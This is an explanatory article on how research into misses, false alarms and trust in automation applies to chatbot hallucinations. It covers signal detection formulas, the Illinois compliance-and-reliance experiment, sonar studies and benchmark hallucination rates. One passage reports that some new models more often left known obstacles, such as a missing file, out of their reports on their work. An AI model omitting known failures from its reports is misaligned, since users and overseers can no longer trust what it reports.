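# Hallucinations compared with misses and false alarms in research on trust in automation

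## Misses, false alarms and hallucinations: what the terms mean

Misses, false alarms and hallucinations are errors that automated systems make when people use them to find something out. If a smoke detector stays silent during a kitchen fire, that is a miss. If burnt toast sets it off, that is a false alarm. If a chatbot supports its answer with a paper that doesn't exist, naming plausible authors and a real journal, that is a hallucination.

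Psychologists and engineers have studied misses and false alarms for decades, mostly in places where people work alongside a machine that monitors for problems, such as cockpits, radiology departments and airport luggage checks. Much of this research, known as trust in automation, examines how people change their behaviour after the machine makes an error. Hallucinations arrived with large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which write fluent text in reply to almost any request. Whether the older findings apply to hallucinations depends a good deal on whether the user discovers the error. When burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, anyone nearby can recognise the false alarm within seconds. A person who reads an invented reference may spot it at once, learn of it months later from somebody else, or never find out, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same effect on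 trust in each case.

### Signal detection

The terms "miss" and "false alarm" come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how a person or device tells a real signal from background noise. The signal is either present or absent, and the detector either reports a signal or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Detector sounds | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Hit | Miss |
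| No fire | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Detectors err because their evidence is ambiguous. A smoke detector measures particles in the air. A fire usually produces more particles than toast does, but a smouldering cushion may produce fewer than a badly burnt slice, so the two ranges overlap. The designer has to pick a threshold, a particle count above which the alarm sounds. Lowering the threshold helps the detector catch more fires but also causes more false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect. As long as the ranges overlap, no threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed fires.

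How well the detector separates fire from toast, wherever the threshold sits, is its sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, the share of real signals that the detector reports. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of signal-free occasions on which it sounds. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the standard bell curve: one half gives 0, 85 percent gives about 1.04 and 10 percent gives about −1.28. A detector with 85 percent hits and 10 percent false alarms therefore has a d′ of z(H) − z(F) = 1.04 + 1.28, or about 2.32. If it sounded equally often with and without a signal, d′ would be zero. The formula is based on two bell curves, assumed equally wide, one for the evidence when the signal is present and one for the evidence when it is absent, and d′ is the distance between their peaks.

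The threshold has a formula of its own, which Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, give as

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A value of zero means the detector has no bias toward reporting a signal or not reporting one. Positive values mean a strict threshold, with fewer false alarms and more misses; negative values mean the opposite.

Two aids can thus tell signal from noise equally well and still behave very differently. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton built such aids for *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*. Students operated a drill in a simulated mine while a tone signalled that a cart in a hidden window was ready to go. The researchers aimed for a d′ of 2.32 throughout and varied only the threshold, so that one group's aid sounded readily and another's missed a third of the carts.

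### What an alarm is worth

Hit rates and false-alarm rates describe a detector to somebody who already knows where the fires were. The person in bed at three in the morning has the reverse problem: the alarm is sounding, and is there a fire? The answer is the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability of a signal given an alarm. Its counterpart for silence is the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that there is no signal given that the detector has stayed quiet. Both follow from Bayes' theorem, with p standing for the base rate, the share of all occasions on which the signal is present:

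PPV = H·p / [H·p + F·(1 − p)]

NPV = (1 − F)·(1 − p) / [(1 − F)·(1 − p) + (1 − H)·p]

False alarms lower the PPV, and misses lower the NPV. Here are three of the mining aids, with the threshold and both predictive values calculated for a signal that is present one time in ten.

| Hits | False alarms | Threshold c | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10% | 0.12 | 49% | 98% |
| 75% | 5% | 0.49 | 63% | 97% |
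| 67% | 3% | 0.72 | 71% | 96% |

A stricter threshold makes each alarm more likely to be correct and each silence slightly less likely to be. The base rate matters at least as much. If the signal is present one time in a hundred, the aid with 85 percent hits is right in only 8 percent of its alarms, although the aid itself hasn't changed. Fires are rarer than that in most kitchens, so a working smoke detector can be wrong nearly every time it goes off.

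### Trust, and what people do

Trust is the user's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by asking for ratings. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) reviewed the field and found that some operators reported high trust in an automated system but switched to manual control anyway. Others reported low trust in a poor system but still relied on it, particularly when they had too much else to do. Workload, perceived risk and self-confidence all affect whether people act on their trust, so a trust rating alone is weak evidence of how anyone will behave.

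Researchers divide people's behaviour with alarms into compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting as the alarm indicates when it sounds, such as by leaving the building. Reliance means acting as if all is well when the alarm is silent, such as by sleeping soundly. In principle, compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV, but Wiczorek and colleagues, like several teams before them, found that false alarms lowered reliance as well.

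Their experiment also shows how to put a number on the two behaviours. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, a stand-in for luggage screening. In some blocks of trials a red or green cue came up beforehand, red for "threat" and green for "no threat", and in other blocks the students had only their own eyes. Each student is a detector too, with a threshold of his or her own, and the cue ought to shift it:

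Compliance = c(no cue available) − c(red cue)

Reliance = c(green cue) − c(no cue available)

A score of zero means the cue did not change how readily the student called a threat. The score uses a baseline because some people call threats readily with or without help, and a raw count of agreements with the red cue would include calls they would have made anyway.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Zuniga and colleagues reverse "compliance" and "reliance", so that agreeing with an alert is called reliance. Researchers studying language models use "reliance" more broadly, for any use of a system's output. "Dependence" is a safer word for acting on a system's output in general, whether or not alarms are involved.

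Calibration is the match between a person's trust in or dependence on a system and the system's real accuracy. People can trust or depend on a system too much or too little. In the digit task, the better cues alone had a d′ of 3.03, while students who had both the cue and the picture reached 2.39 at best, so they would have scored higher by always following the cue. With language models, the usual worry is that people accept too much, but under-use is also a calibration failure.

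### Where a hallucination fits

In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) starts from a common definition of hallucination, "plausible yet nonfactual content", and adds that the model often gives no sign that it has invented anything. Plausibility matters in this definition because nobody would cite an obviously wrong reply, such as a string of random letters.

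Hallucinations differ in what they conflict with. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts material the user supplied. In Cossio's example, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a model's summary says the agency rejected it. An extrinsic hallucination, like the non-existent paper, conflicts with the training data or the world. The difference matters because a user can check a summary against the article they supplied, but has no such source at hand after asking an open question.

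There is also a much wider, formal definition, which Cossio takes from a mathematical paper. Suppose that every question s has exactly one correct output, f(s). A model hallucinates with respect to f if, after any finite amount of training, there is still some question s on which its output differs from f(s). The paper uses this definition to prove that for every computable model there is some f that the model will get wrong. The definition is not much help with trust, because it counts an honest "I don't know" as a mistake whenever the question has an answer. A reader would see that admission very differently from an invented court case.

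On the narrower definition, a fabrication (the usual synonym for a hallucination) resembles a false alarm. In both, the system asserts something false, and a person who acts on it wastes effort or does harm. The counterpart of a miss is an omission, where the answer leaves out something it needed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports, for example, that in two tests the company's new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the finding from the models' system card, the safety document OpenAI publishes with a release, where the obstacles are described as "known". A user who sees no trouble in such a report is in much the same position as the household with the silent detector.

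The comparison is useful, but it fits badly in several places.

When a detector is silent, people conclude that there is no fire, and the NPV is the probability that they are right. A model's written answer has no equivalent silent state. The model can decline to answer, but "I don't know" leads the user to look elsewhere, whereas a detector's silence leads the user to think no action is needed. The closest equivalent to silence is what an answer leaves out, and readers find that reassuring only if they assume the answer is complete.

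This causes trouble for the arithmetic as well. A false-alarm rate needs a denominator, the number of occasions on which there was nothing to report. For an essay about vaccines nobody can count the falsehoods it might have contained and did not. Without that count there is no F, and without F there is no d′ and no NPV. A cousin of the PPV does survive, namely the share of an answer's claims that are true, and so does a hit rate if somebody first draws up a list of the points the answer needed. (Give a language model a yes-or-no job, such as flagging scans that show a tumour, and it becomes an ordinary detector to which all the formulas apply again.)

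Hallucinations are usually harder to check for, too. The students hunting for the digit 3 had the picture in front of them, and the students in the simulated mine could look at the cart with one click. But people often ask a chatbot a question because they do not have the information, and they cannot tell an invented reference from a real one without searching for it. Some of these checks take only a minute, but the user has to think of making them, and a confident, well-written paragraph gives them little reason to do so.

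One answer can contain both a fabrication and an omission. An alarm occasion falls into exactly one of the four cells in the table above, but the Ebola summary falls into two because it reports a rejection that never happened and leaves out an approval that did. Longer answers mix the errors more freely, with an invented trial in one paragraph and a missing side effect in the next. Published categories do not clearly separate the two errors, since Cossio counts some omissions as hallucinations when the missing detail was crucial enough to misrepresent the document. For the study of trust, it seems better to keep them apart, because a fabrication at least gives readers something on the page to doubt, while an omission does not.

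### The error rate a user sees

In the mining experiment, the aid missed between 9 and 33 percent of the carts that were ready, depending on the group. Students who took those misses into account should have checked the cart more often on their own initiative when the aid missed more, but Zuniga and colleagues found no such difference. They point out that nothing on the screen told the students about a miss, and suggest that making misses explicit might have changed the result. This is weak evidence about how people respond to unannounced errors, because each group had only about fifteen students and checking the cart took so little effort that they had little reason to do it less. Still, it would be odd if people adjusted to errors they did not know about.

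A simple formula captures the idea. Call the share of errors that users notice the detection rate. Then

seen error rate = true error rate × detection rate

If 10 percent of an assistant's answers contain a fabrication and its user notices 30 percent of those, the user sees a fabrication in 3 percent of answers. To this user, the assistant looks the same as one that fabricates in 3 percent of answers would look to a reader who catches every case. A user who sensibly bases trust on experience would conclude that 97 percent of answers are free of fabrications, when the real figure is 90 percent. The user has made no mistake in reasoning, but didn't notice the fabrications in the other 7 percent of answers.

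Drnec and colleagues report a rule of thumb from the automation literature that most people will keep using an aid, and benefit from it, as long as its errors are predictable and its error rate is roughly 30 percent or lower. Suppose people respond to the error rate they notice, and an assistant is wrong in half of its answers. If its users noticed fewer than 60 percent of the errors, the rate they noticed would be below 30 percent and they would keep using it. They might not benefit from it, though, because the rule comes from settings where operators could usually tell how the machine was doing.

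The formula leaves out false suspicions. Users sometimes doubt a true statement, and this may well lower their opinion of the assistant as much as noticing a real fabrication does. If the same user wrongly suspects 5 percent of the sound answers, that adds 4.5 points (5 percent of the remaining 90). The assistant then appears to err in 7.5 percent of its answers, more than double the figure from noticed fabrications alone. With enough false suspicion, an assistant could seem less accurate than it is.

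The detection rate also depends on more than the assistant. It presumably varies with the reader's knowledge, the subject and the time available for checking. It also changes over time, because users discover some errors late. An error discovered in June was not included in the rate the user saw in January, and by June the user may have built months of work on the answer. The formula counts only errors. Experiments are needed to determine how much each error reduces trust, and whether a late discovery reduces it more than an early one.

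### How often current assistants fabricate

The true rate depends heavily on what people ask and on how the tester counts. One current measure is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a company that compares AI models. It consists of factual questions from business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, and a model may decline to answer without penalty. The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is not the share of answers that are wrong. It is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that failed to be correct:

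hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

It measures how often a model that does not give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of a partial answer or no answer.

Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on this measure in late 2026, at 4 percent each. The denominator excludes correct answers, so their wrong answers are an even smaller share of all questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79 percent, and has the best net score, 67. The net score is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12 percent of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is roughly 57 percent, because those 12 points are divided by the 21 percent of questions it did not get right. A user's experience is closer to the 12 percent, or, leaving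 partial answers aside, to the 13 percent of its attempted answers that are wrong.

OpenAI's models have also improved on the same measure. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, against 92 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of correct answers rose by 4 points. These figures come from the earlier version of the test and are not directly comparable with those from version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy and so lowers most models' scores. Still, models have clearly improved since the test first came out, when Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best scored only slightly above zero, with barely more right answers than wrong ones.

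For a language model, the trade-off between misses and false alarms lies in when to answer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 did 7 points better on the test than Opus 4.8, but it answered more often when unsure, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 percent. In alarm terms, it is a somewhat more sensitive detector with a lower threshold. A model that knows little can still get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly everything it does not know. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by present standards, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8 percent.

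These figures do not measure how often assistants fabricate in everyday use. The questions are deliberately hard, so ordinary requests probably produce fewer wrong answers, and the test covers factual recall, not whether an assistant summarises a document faithfully or omits something important. Even on questions this hard, the seen rate could be small. If a user asked Claude Fable 5.2 only such questions and noticed 30 percent of its errors, as in the example above, the user would notice an error in fewer than 4 answers out of 100.

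## The 2007 Illinois experiment: false alarms did more harm than misses

The seen error rate counts every noticed error equally. Researchers who study alarms have long suspected that this is too simple, because false alarms and misses seem to change people's behaviour differently even when people notice both. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested this at the University of Illinois. They gave students a warning aid that made the same kind of error dozens of times and measured how the students' work suffered. Their paper appeared in *Human Factors* in 2007, a year after the technical report that describes the experiment.

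### Meyer's prediction

The experiment tested an idea from Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher in Israel. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), he found that people made poor use of a warning system whether or not its warnings were valid, and he suggested that trust in such a system might have two dimensions, compliance and reliance. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), he worked out how people ought to respond to warnings and treated compliance and reliance as distinct responses. If they are distinct, false alarms should lower only compliance, and misses should lower only reliance.

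A rational person would behave in exactly this way. Suppose that acting for nothing costs W and that doing nothing in real danger costs L. When the alarm sounds, acting costs (1 − PPV)·W on average and ignoring it costs PPV·L, so acting is the cheaper choice if

PPV > W / (W + L)

When the alarm is silent, the same reasoning makes it cheaper to carry on as normal if

NPV > L / (W + L)

Of the two predictive values, only the PPV appears in the first condition and only the NPV in the second. Someone woken by a smoke alarm needs to know how often its alarms are genuine, not how many fires it has missed. The relative harm of the two errors also matters a great deal. If sleeping through a fire is 1,000 times as bad as a needless trip to the pavement, it makes sense to get up for an alarm that is right once in a thousand times, but going back to sleep when the alarm is silent makes sense only if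 the NPV is above 99.9 percent. A few misses can therefore make reliance unreasonable, while compliance can remain reasonable despite a great many false alarms.

In practice, the two predictive values are partly linked because the hit rate H affects both. If a detector misses more fires but still sounds as often for toast, a smaller share of its alarms will be real, which lowers the PPV. This link disappears only when an aid never makes one of the two errors. With no false alarms, the PPV stays at 1 however many signals the aid misses, and with no misses, the NPV stays at 1 however many false alarms it gives. The Illinois team built its aids this way, which made them unrealistic but gave Meyer's prediction a clean test.

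### The "cry wolf" effect

Half of the prediction is familiar from the fable of the shepherd boy: when an alarm has been wrong often enough, people respond to it late or stop responding. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect, and Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1983 work by Breznitz for the name in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors often have a low PPV, and that designers usually lower it further by choosing a low threshold because they assume a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe report that well over half of the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of converging aircraft.

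If Meyer was right, this policy would do limited harm. People would respond more slowly to alarms, but they could still work undisturbed whenever the system was quiet, because they would know it rarely missed anything.

### Evidence from simulated drones

The first Illinois studies seemed to support him. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) ran two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone and looked for targets on the ground while an unreliable aid monitored the aircraft's systems for failures. They handled system failures worse when the aid gave false alarms, and did worse on the other tasks when it missed failures. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were "relatively independent".

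Eye tracking in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) complicated this finding. In the study, 39 student pilots flew a similar mission, each with a perfect aid, no aid, or one of two aids that were right 60 percent of the time. One of the faulty aids made mostly false alarms and the other mostly misses. The researchers recorded how long pilots who were inspecting a target took to look at the system gauges when an alert sounded.

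| Aid | First look at the gauges | Failures detected when busy | Share of gaze on the gauges in quiet periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 s (from the failure) | 92% | 13.0% |
| Perfect | 4.5 s | 100% | 5.7% |
| Mostly false alarms | 16 s | 42% | 11.3% |
| Mostly misses | 4.0 s | 58% | 18.6% |

The second column shows the cry-wolf effect. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked as promptly as those with a perfect one, while false alarms made pilots wait nearly as long as if they had no aid. The false-alarm group then spent about seven seconds longer than the perfect-aid group studying the gauges before responding.

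The last column fits the prediction less well. Pilots whose aid gave false alarms had little reason to watch the gauges in quiet periods, since the aid caught nearly every failure. Yet they looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid, and not noticeably less than pilots with no aid. Wickens and colleagues suspected that false alarms had made these pilots distrust the aid in general. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the aid missed one failure in ten, which justified some watching, and each pilot met only three false alarms in the whole experiment.

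### A bad gauge and a drifting ball

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested the hint properly. They replaced the drone with two simpler tasks and raised the number of errors from two or three to 32. The 32 students who took part earned nine dollars an hour plus a performance bonus, and were told to give both tasks equal priority.

Each student used a joystick to keep a ball on target in the upper part of the screen. The ball drifted towards the edge of its box as soon as the student stopped correcting it, so even a brief lapse of attention showed up as tracking error. The lower part of the screen had a gauge that the researchers had deliberately made hard to read. A yellow bar showed the thousands, a moving needle showed the hundreds, and two boxes above the dial gave a safe value and a permitted deviation. If the boxes read 5500 and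 800 and the dial read roughly 5975, the student had to work out that the gauge was about 475 off and therefore still safe. The numbers changed on every trial.

Students completed 20 practice trials and then 80 trials of 30 seconds each. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range 5 to 12 seconds after the start and stayed outside it until the student pressed a key or the trial ended. Students therefore had at least 18 seconds to spot the failure. They could respond only once per trial and could not take a response back. After each trial, the screen flashed green if the student had been right and red if wrong.

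One group worked without an aid. The others had an aid that said "one" to report a failure. These are the counts the researchers set for each aid and the predictive values calculated from them.

| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 56% | 100% |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 56% |

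A student who always followed either of the two faulty aids would have been right in 48 of 80 trials, or 60 percent. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded 72 times, 40 of them correctly, and its 8 silences were all correct. The miss-prone aid was silent 72 times, 40 of them correctly, and its 8 alarms were all correct. Each aid was therefore fully reliable in 8 trials and little better than chance in the other 72. The aids also have the same d′, about 1.4 if each zero is counted as half an error (otherwise the formula gives infinity), with thresholds of −1.54 and +1.54. If the students did worse with one aid, it cannot be because that aid gave them less information.

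A sensible student with the false-alarm-prone aid would ignore the gauge until the aid gave an alert, then read the gauge carefully. With the miss-prone aid, the student would press the key as soon as an alert came and otherwise watch the gauge. The researchers had told the students which kind of error to expect, so nobody had to discover it by trial and error.

### What happened

Dixon and colleagues dropped one student from the miss-prone group for exceptionally poor tracking, which left seven in that group and eight in each of the others.

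| | No aid | Perfect aid | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' own d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time when the aid correctly sounded | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreement with correct alarms | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with correct silences | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreement with wrong output | – | – | 35% | 5% |

Misses had the effects Meyer had predicted. When the miss-prone aid gave one of its rare alarms, students agreed with it every time and pressed the key in 0.37 seconds, as fast as students with a perfect aid and too fast to have read the gauge first. Thirty-two misses had reduced their reliance on the aid but not their compliance with it. They kept watching the gauge when the aid was silent, and their tracking was worse than that of students with the perfect aid.

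False alarms slowed students' responses to genuine alarms to 1.69 seconds, more than four times the response time with either of the other aids. These students still agreed with 93 percent of the genuine alarms, but apparently only after checking the gauge themselves. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than both the miss-prone group and the students with no aid. The agreement rates imply that they got about 82 percent of trials right, compared with 89 percent for the miss-prone group.

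Students agreed with the aid only 5 percent of the time when it missed a failure, but 35 percent of the time when it reported a failure that did not exist. Dixon and colleagues treat the 35 percent as a sign of low compliance, since students rejected the other two thirds of the false alarms. But an unaided student with a d′ of 3.03 and no bias either way would report a failure in only about 6 percent of the trials that had none. By that standard, the false alarms often misled students, even though they knew that the aid gave false alarms and had plenty of time to check. Their distrust of the alarms, known as the cry-wolf effect, slowed them down but did not prevent these errors.

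The tracking results are the main evidence against Meyer because they show that false alarms lowered reliance as well as compliance. The researchers counted tracking error only from the start of each trial until a failure or a false alarm occurred, so they were measuring what students did while the aid was silent and nothing was wrong. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid could safely have ignored the gauge during this time, because their aid never missed a failure. Yet they tracked worse than both the students with a perfect aid and those with no aid. The result was the same when the researchers looked only at trials in which no failure occurred and the aid gave no alarm.

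False alarms did more harm than misses to both speed and accuracy on the gauge task. They also harmed tracking, though the experiment does not show that they harmed it more than misses did. Average tracking error was higher with false alarms (243) than with misses (182), but the difference was not statistically significant.

### How firm is the asymmetry?

The finding that misses leave compliance unchanged is weaker than it may look, because each group had only seven or eight students and a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The miss-prone aid's alarms were also always right, so students had little reason to comply with them less, whereas real detectors produce both misses and false alarms. The digit experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues avoided this problem by making every cue wrong some of the time, and the asymmetry remained. Green cues were right 90 percent of the time in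 both groups. Students relied on them when the red cues were right 95 percent of the time, but showed no reliance on them when the red cues were right only 75 percent of the time.

A study from the same university found the opposite. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer with a joystick while an alert warned of approaching aircraft. In one experiment the alert made as many misses as false alarms, and in the other it made four false alarms for every miss. The pilots complied less with the alert that made more false alarms, but they steered better and recognised conflicts more accurately. The researchers concluded that designers had good reason to accept extra false alarms. Meyer would expect this result, because people can attend more freely to other things when an alert misses less. Wickens and Colcombe also explained why results on secondary tasks were mixed. Lowering an alert's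 threshold makes its silence more trustworthy, which helps the secondary task, but it also produces more alarms, each of which interrupts. The net effect depends on how many errors of each kind an aid makes and how disruptive its alarms are, so false alarms are not always worse than misses for the secondary task.

The experiment also leaves open whether people have a single level of trust in an aid, which false alarms lower further than misses do. If reliance is more easily damaged than compliance, a modest loss of trust would damage only reliance and a larger one would damage both, which would produce the pattern in the tracking and response times. Dixon and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out from their data. The agreement rates do not fit easily with the simplest version of this explanation, though. Students agreed less with correct alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid,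 and less with correct silences from the miss-prone aid. If one level of trust governed both kinds of agreement, students should have agreed less with both the correct alarms and the correct silences of the aid they trusted less.

### Why would false alarms spoil silence?

Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations and do not choose between them.

The simplest explanation for the greater harm from false alarms is that sounds grab attention. The false-alarm-prone aid spoke in 72 trials, the perfect one in 40 and the miss-prone one in 8, so the first group was interrupted far more often than the others. This may well matter, but the interruptions would have to affect tracking in later trials, because the researchers measured tracking in each trial before the aid had spoken.

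Alternatively, the students may have been preparing for the next alarm. They knew the aid would sound an alarm in nine trials out of ten and that they would then have to read a difficult gauge, so they may have worked out the safe range in advance. The researchers doubt this because the students responded slowly, and preparation should have made them faster. But they might have been even slower without it. If they were preparing, that would explain their poorer tracking, and they may still have believed that silence meant safety.

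The explanation most relevant to hallucinations is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. An operator can see at once that nothing is wrong when a false alarm sounds, but may not learn of a miss until the end of the trial, if at all. False alarms are also often annoying, and a person who keeps noticing them may decide that the aid is bad and stop distinguishing between what it does well and what it does badly. On this view, false alarms do more damage because people see more of them, or see them more vividly, even if the errors themselves are no worse. This is the idea of the seen error rate applied to alarms.

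Dixon found support for this in three experiments from his doctoral research, *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2006). He reports that errors of one kind also changed behaviour they should not have affected, and that this effect disappeared when he made the errors less noticeable.

However, the Illinois students' results fit the explanation poorly if "noticeable" means how many errors people catch. The students overrode 95 percent of the misses but only 65 percent of the false alarms. They also caught misses quickly. The miss-prone group's response time averaged 0.88 seconds over all failures, which works out at about one second for the failures that the aid missed. If noticeability explains the asymmetry here, it must be because a false alarm is more intrusive. It interrupts the tracking task and makes the student read the gauge unnecessarily, whereas a student who catches a miss was already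 looking at the gauge.

Wiczorek and colleagues raise a similar doubt, because their red and green cues were equally visible and students learned after every trial whether they had been right. They suggest that people may still attend more closely to alarms, or that people fear missing something more than acting unnecessarily. In that case, any doubt about the aid, whatever its source, would affect reliance first. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), lean towards fear of missing something. In their experiment, people with a false-alarm-prone aid often double-checked its all-clears when the task was described as cancer screening, but much less when it was described as sorting tissue. They do not consider the question settled, and later experiments have varied both the task and the visibility of the errors.

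### How the setting differs from a chatbot's

The instructions told the Illinois students that their aid was not perfectly reliable and whether to expect false alarms or misses. A chatbot user may know that the system makes mistakes, but not whether the next answer will contain an invented source or leave out a side effect, and the two call for different checks. Whether people expect an error can matter as much as its type. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared wrong advice with missing advice from a decision aid, studying the first failure after a run of correct performance. They criticised earlier comparisons for not separating the type of error from whether people expected it. A fabrication that follows weeks of good answers is much closer to the first failure they studied than to the Illinois experiment,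 where the aid erred in two trials out of five.

The coloured screen matters even more because it exposed the aid's errors. Twice a minute it marked the student's answer, and anyone who had followed the aid into an error saw a red screen within seconds. It graded the student, not the aid, but with only two possible answers, students could easily work out whether the aid had been wrong. This feedback pushes the share of the aid's errors that students notice close to 100 percent for both types, so the experiment compares noticed false alarms with noticed misses and cannot show the effect of unnoticed errors. Without the screen, students would have counted the 35 percent of false alarms they accepted as hits, which would have improved the aid's reputation. Testing the effect of unnoticed errors requires comparing people who notice a hallucination with people who do not, as a later experiment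 with 800 participants did.

Dixon and colleagues write about "operator trust", but they measured behaviour, which can differ from trust here, and did not report asking anyone to rate the aid. Students should double-check an aid whose alarms are wrong 44 percent of the time, so a student who takes an extra second to do so may simply trust it the right amount. Poor tracking during silence is better evidence of a real loss of trust, because the aid had given students no reason to doubt its silences. Even that is uncertain, since a student who read the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm would have tracked just as badly.

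## Sonar and visual-search experiments: what changes the effect of an error

The Illinois students learned after every trial whether their aid had been right. People who search sonar images for naval mines seldom get this feedback, because a mine and a mine-sized rock look similar on the screen. If false alarms harm trust because people notice them, they should harm it less in sonar searches.

### Twice as many false alarms, but no less trust

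In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), Knocton, Hunter and colleagues asked 70 young adults from Dalhousie University in Canada to play a naval commander searching sonar images for mines. The researchers had inserted a synthetic mine into half of the images. In two blocks of 100 images, an aid drew a rectangle around any shape it classified as a mine, using a different threshold in each block. The predictive values below are calculated from the paper's error counts.

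| Setting | Mines found | Mines missed | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 39 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 87% | 80% |
| More false alarms | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 79% | 88% |

The aid was right about 83% of the images under both settings, with a d′ of about 2, so only the mix of errors changed. All participants heard that the aid was imperfect and saw an example of each kind of error. Before each block, one group also heard the setting in use and its false-alarm rate. Participants received no feedback during these blocks and filled in a trust questionnaire after each one.

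Doubling the false alarms made no measurable difference to trust in either group. The group that was told about the false alarms trusted the aid more than the group that was not. This difference was modest, accounting for about 6 percent of the variation in trust between participants, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

Good news about the aid's accuracy is unlikely to explain this result. The script said the aid would give a false alarm in 24 or 12 percent of trials, but those were the percentages for images without a mine. The true figures for all trials were 12 and 6 percent, so anyone who took the script literally expected twice as many false alarms as the aid produced. Knocton and colleagues suggest that the information may have helped by telling people something about how the aid worked. A person who knows that someone set the aid to report doubtful shapes can see a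 false alarm as a consequence of that choice rather than a breakdown.

The informed group trusted the aid more but copied its bias less. When the aid reported mines more readily, the uninformed group did too, and its average threshold fell from 1.12 to 1.01. The informed group's threshold fell only from 1.12 to 1.09. Mines were equally common in both blocks, so participants had no good reason to report them more readily.

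Knocton and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced trust among the uninformed participants. Their results do not support this, since they found no effect of the setting on trust and no sign that its effect differed between the groups.

The null result does not count much against the Illinois finding, because the sonar study tested a smaller contrast. Its two settings differed by six false alarms and six misses in 100 trials, while the Illinois aids differed by 32 of each in 80. The sonar participants would also have had difficulty noticing the aid's errors. In their second block without the aid they were right 84 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the aid. If their errors and the aid's were independent, they would have disagreed with it on about 28 images in 100, with the aid wrong on 14 of those and the participant on 13, so a disagreement would have given them almost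 no indication of who was wrong. Trained sonar operators would probably recognise more of the errors, as Knocton and colleagues acknowledge, and might respond differently.

### A second adviser

In 2023, researchers at Dalhousie reported a mine-detection experiment with a much larger contrast. Fifty students each judged 340 images with advice from an aid that was wrong about 31 percent of the time. For one group, the aid gave false alarms on 25 percent of the images and missed mines on 5.6 percent. The researchers swapped those figures for the other group, so the first group saw about 85 false alarms and the second about 19.

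The students also received computer-generated advice presented as coming from a human "co-commander" in the next room. This advice was wrong 27 percent of the time, with false alarms and misses equally common. On each image the students recorded a first impression, saw both pieces of advice and then gave a final answer.

Trust in the aid fell during the experiment, but it was no lower and fell no faster in the group with more false alarms. This is better evidence than the first sonar experiment provided, though with 25 people in each group, a small difference could still have gone undetected. The researchers had also told the students that the aid compared shapes with a database of known mines, and they suspect that this gave them a reason to excuse its false alarms.

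The type of error affected other attitudes instead. Students with the miss-prone aid trusted the co-commander more, although that difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). They also became more confident in themselves over the session, while students with the false-alarm-prone aid did not. The researchers' explanation is that students who spotted a mine the aid had missed could credit their own skill, or the co-commander's if the co-commander had pointed it out, whereas students who believed a false alarm could not tell it from a hit.

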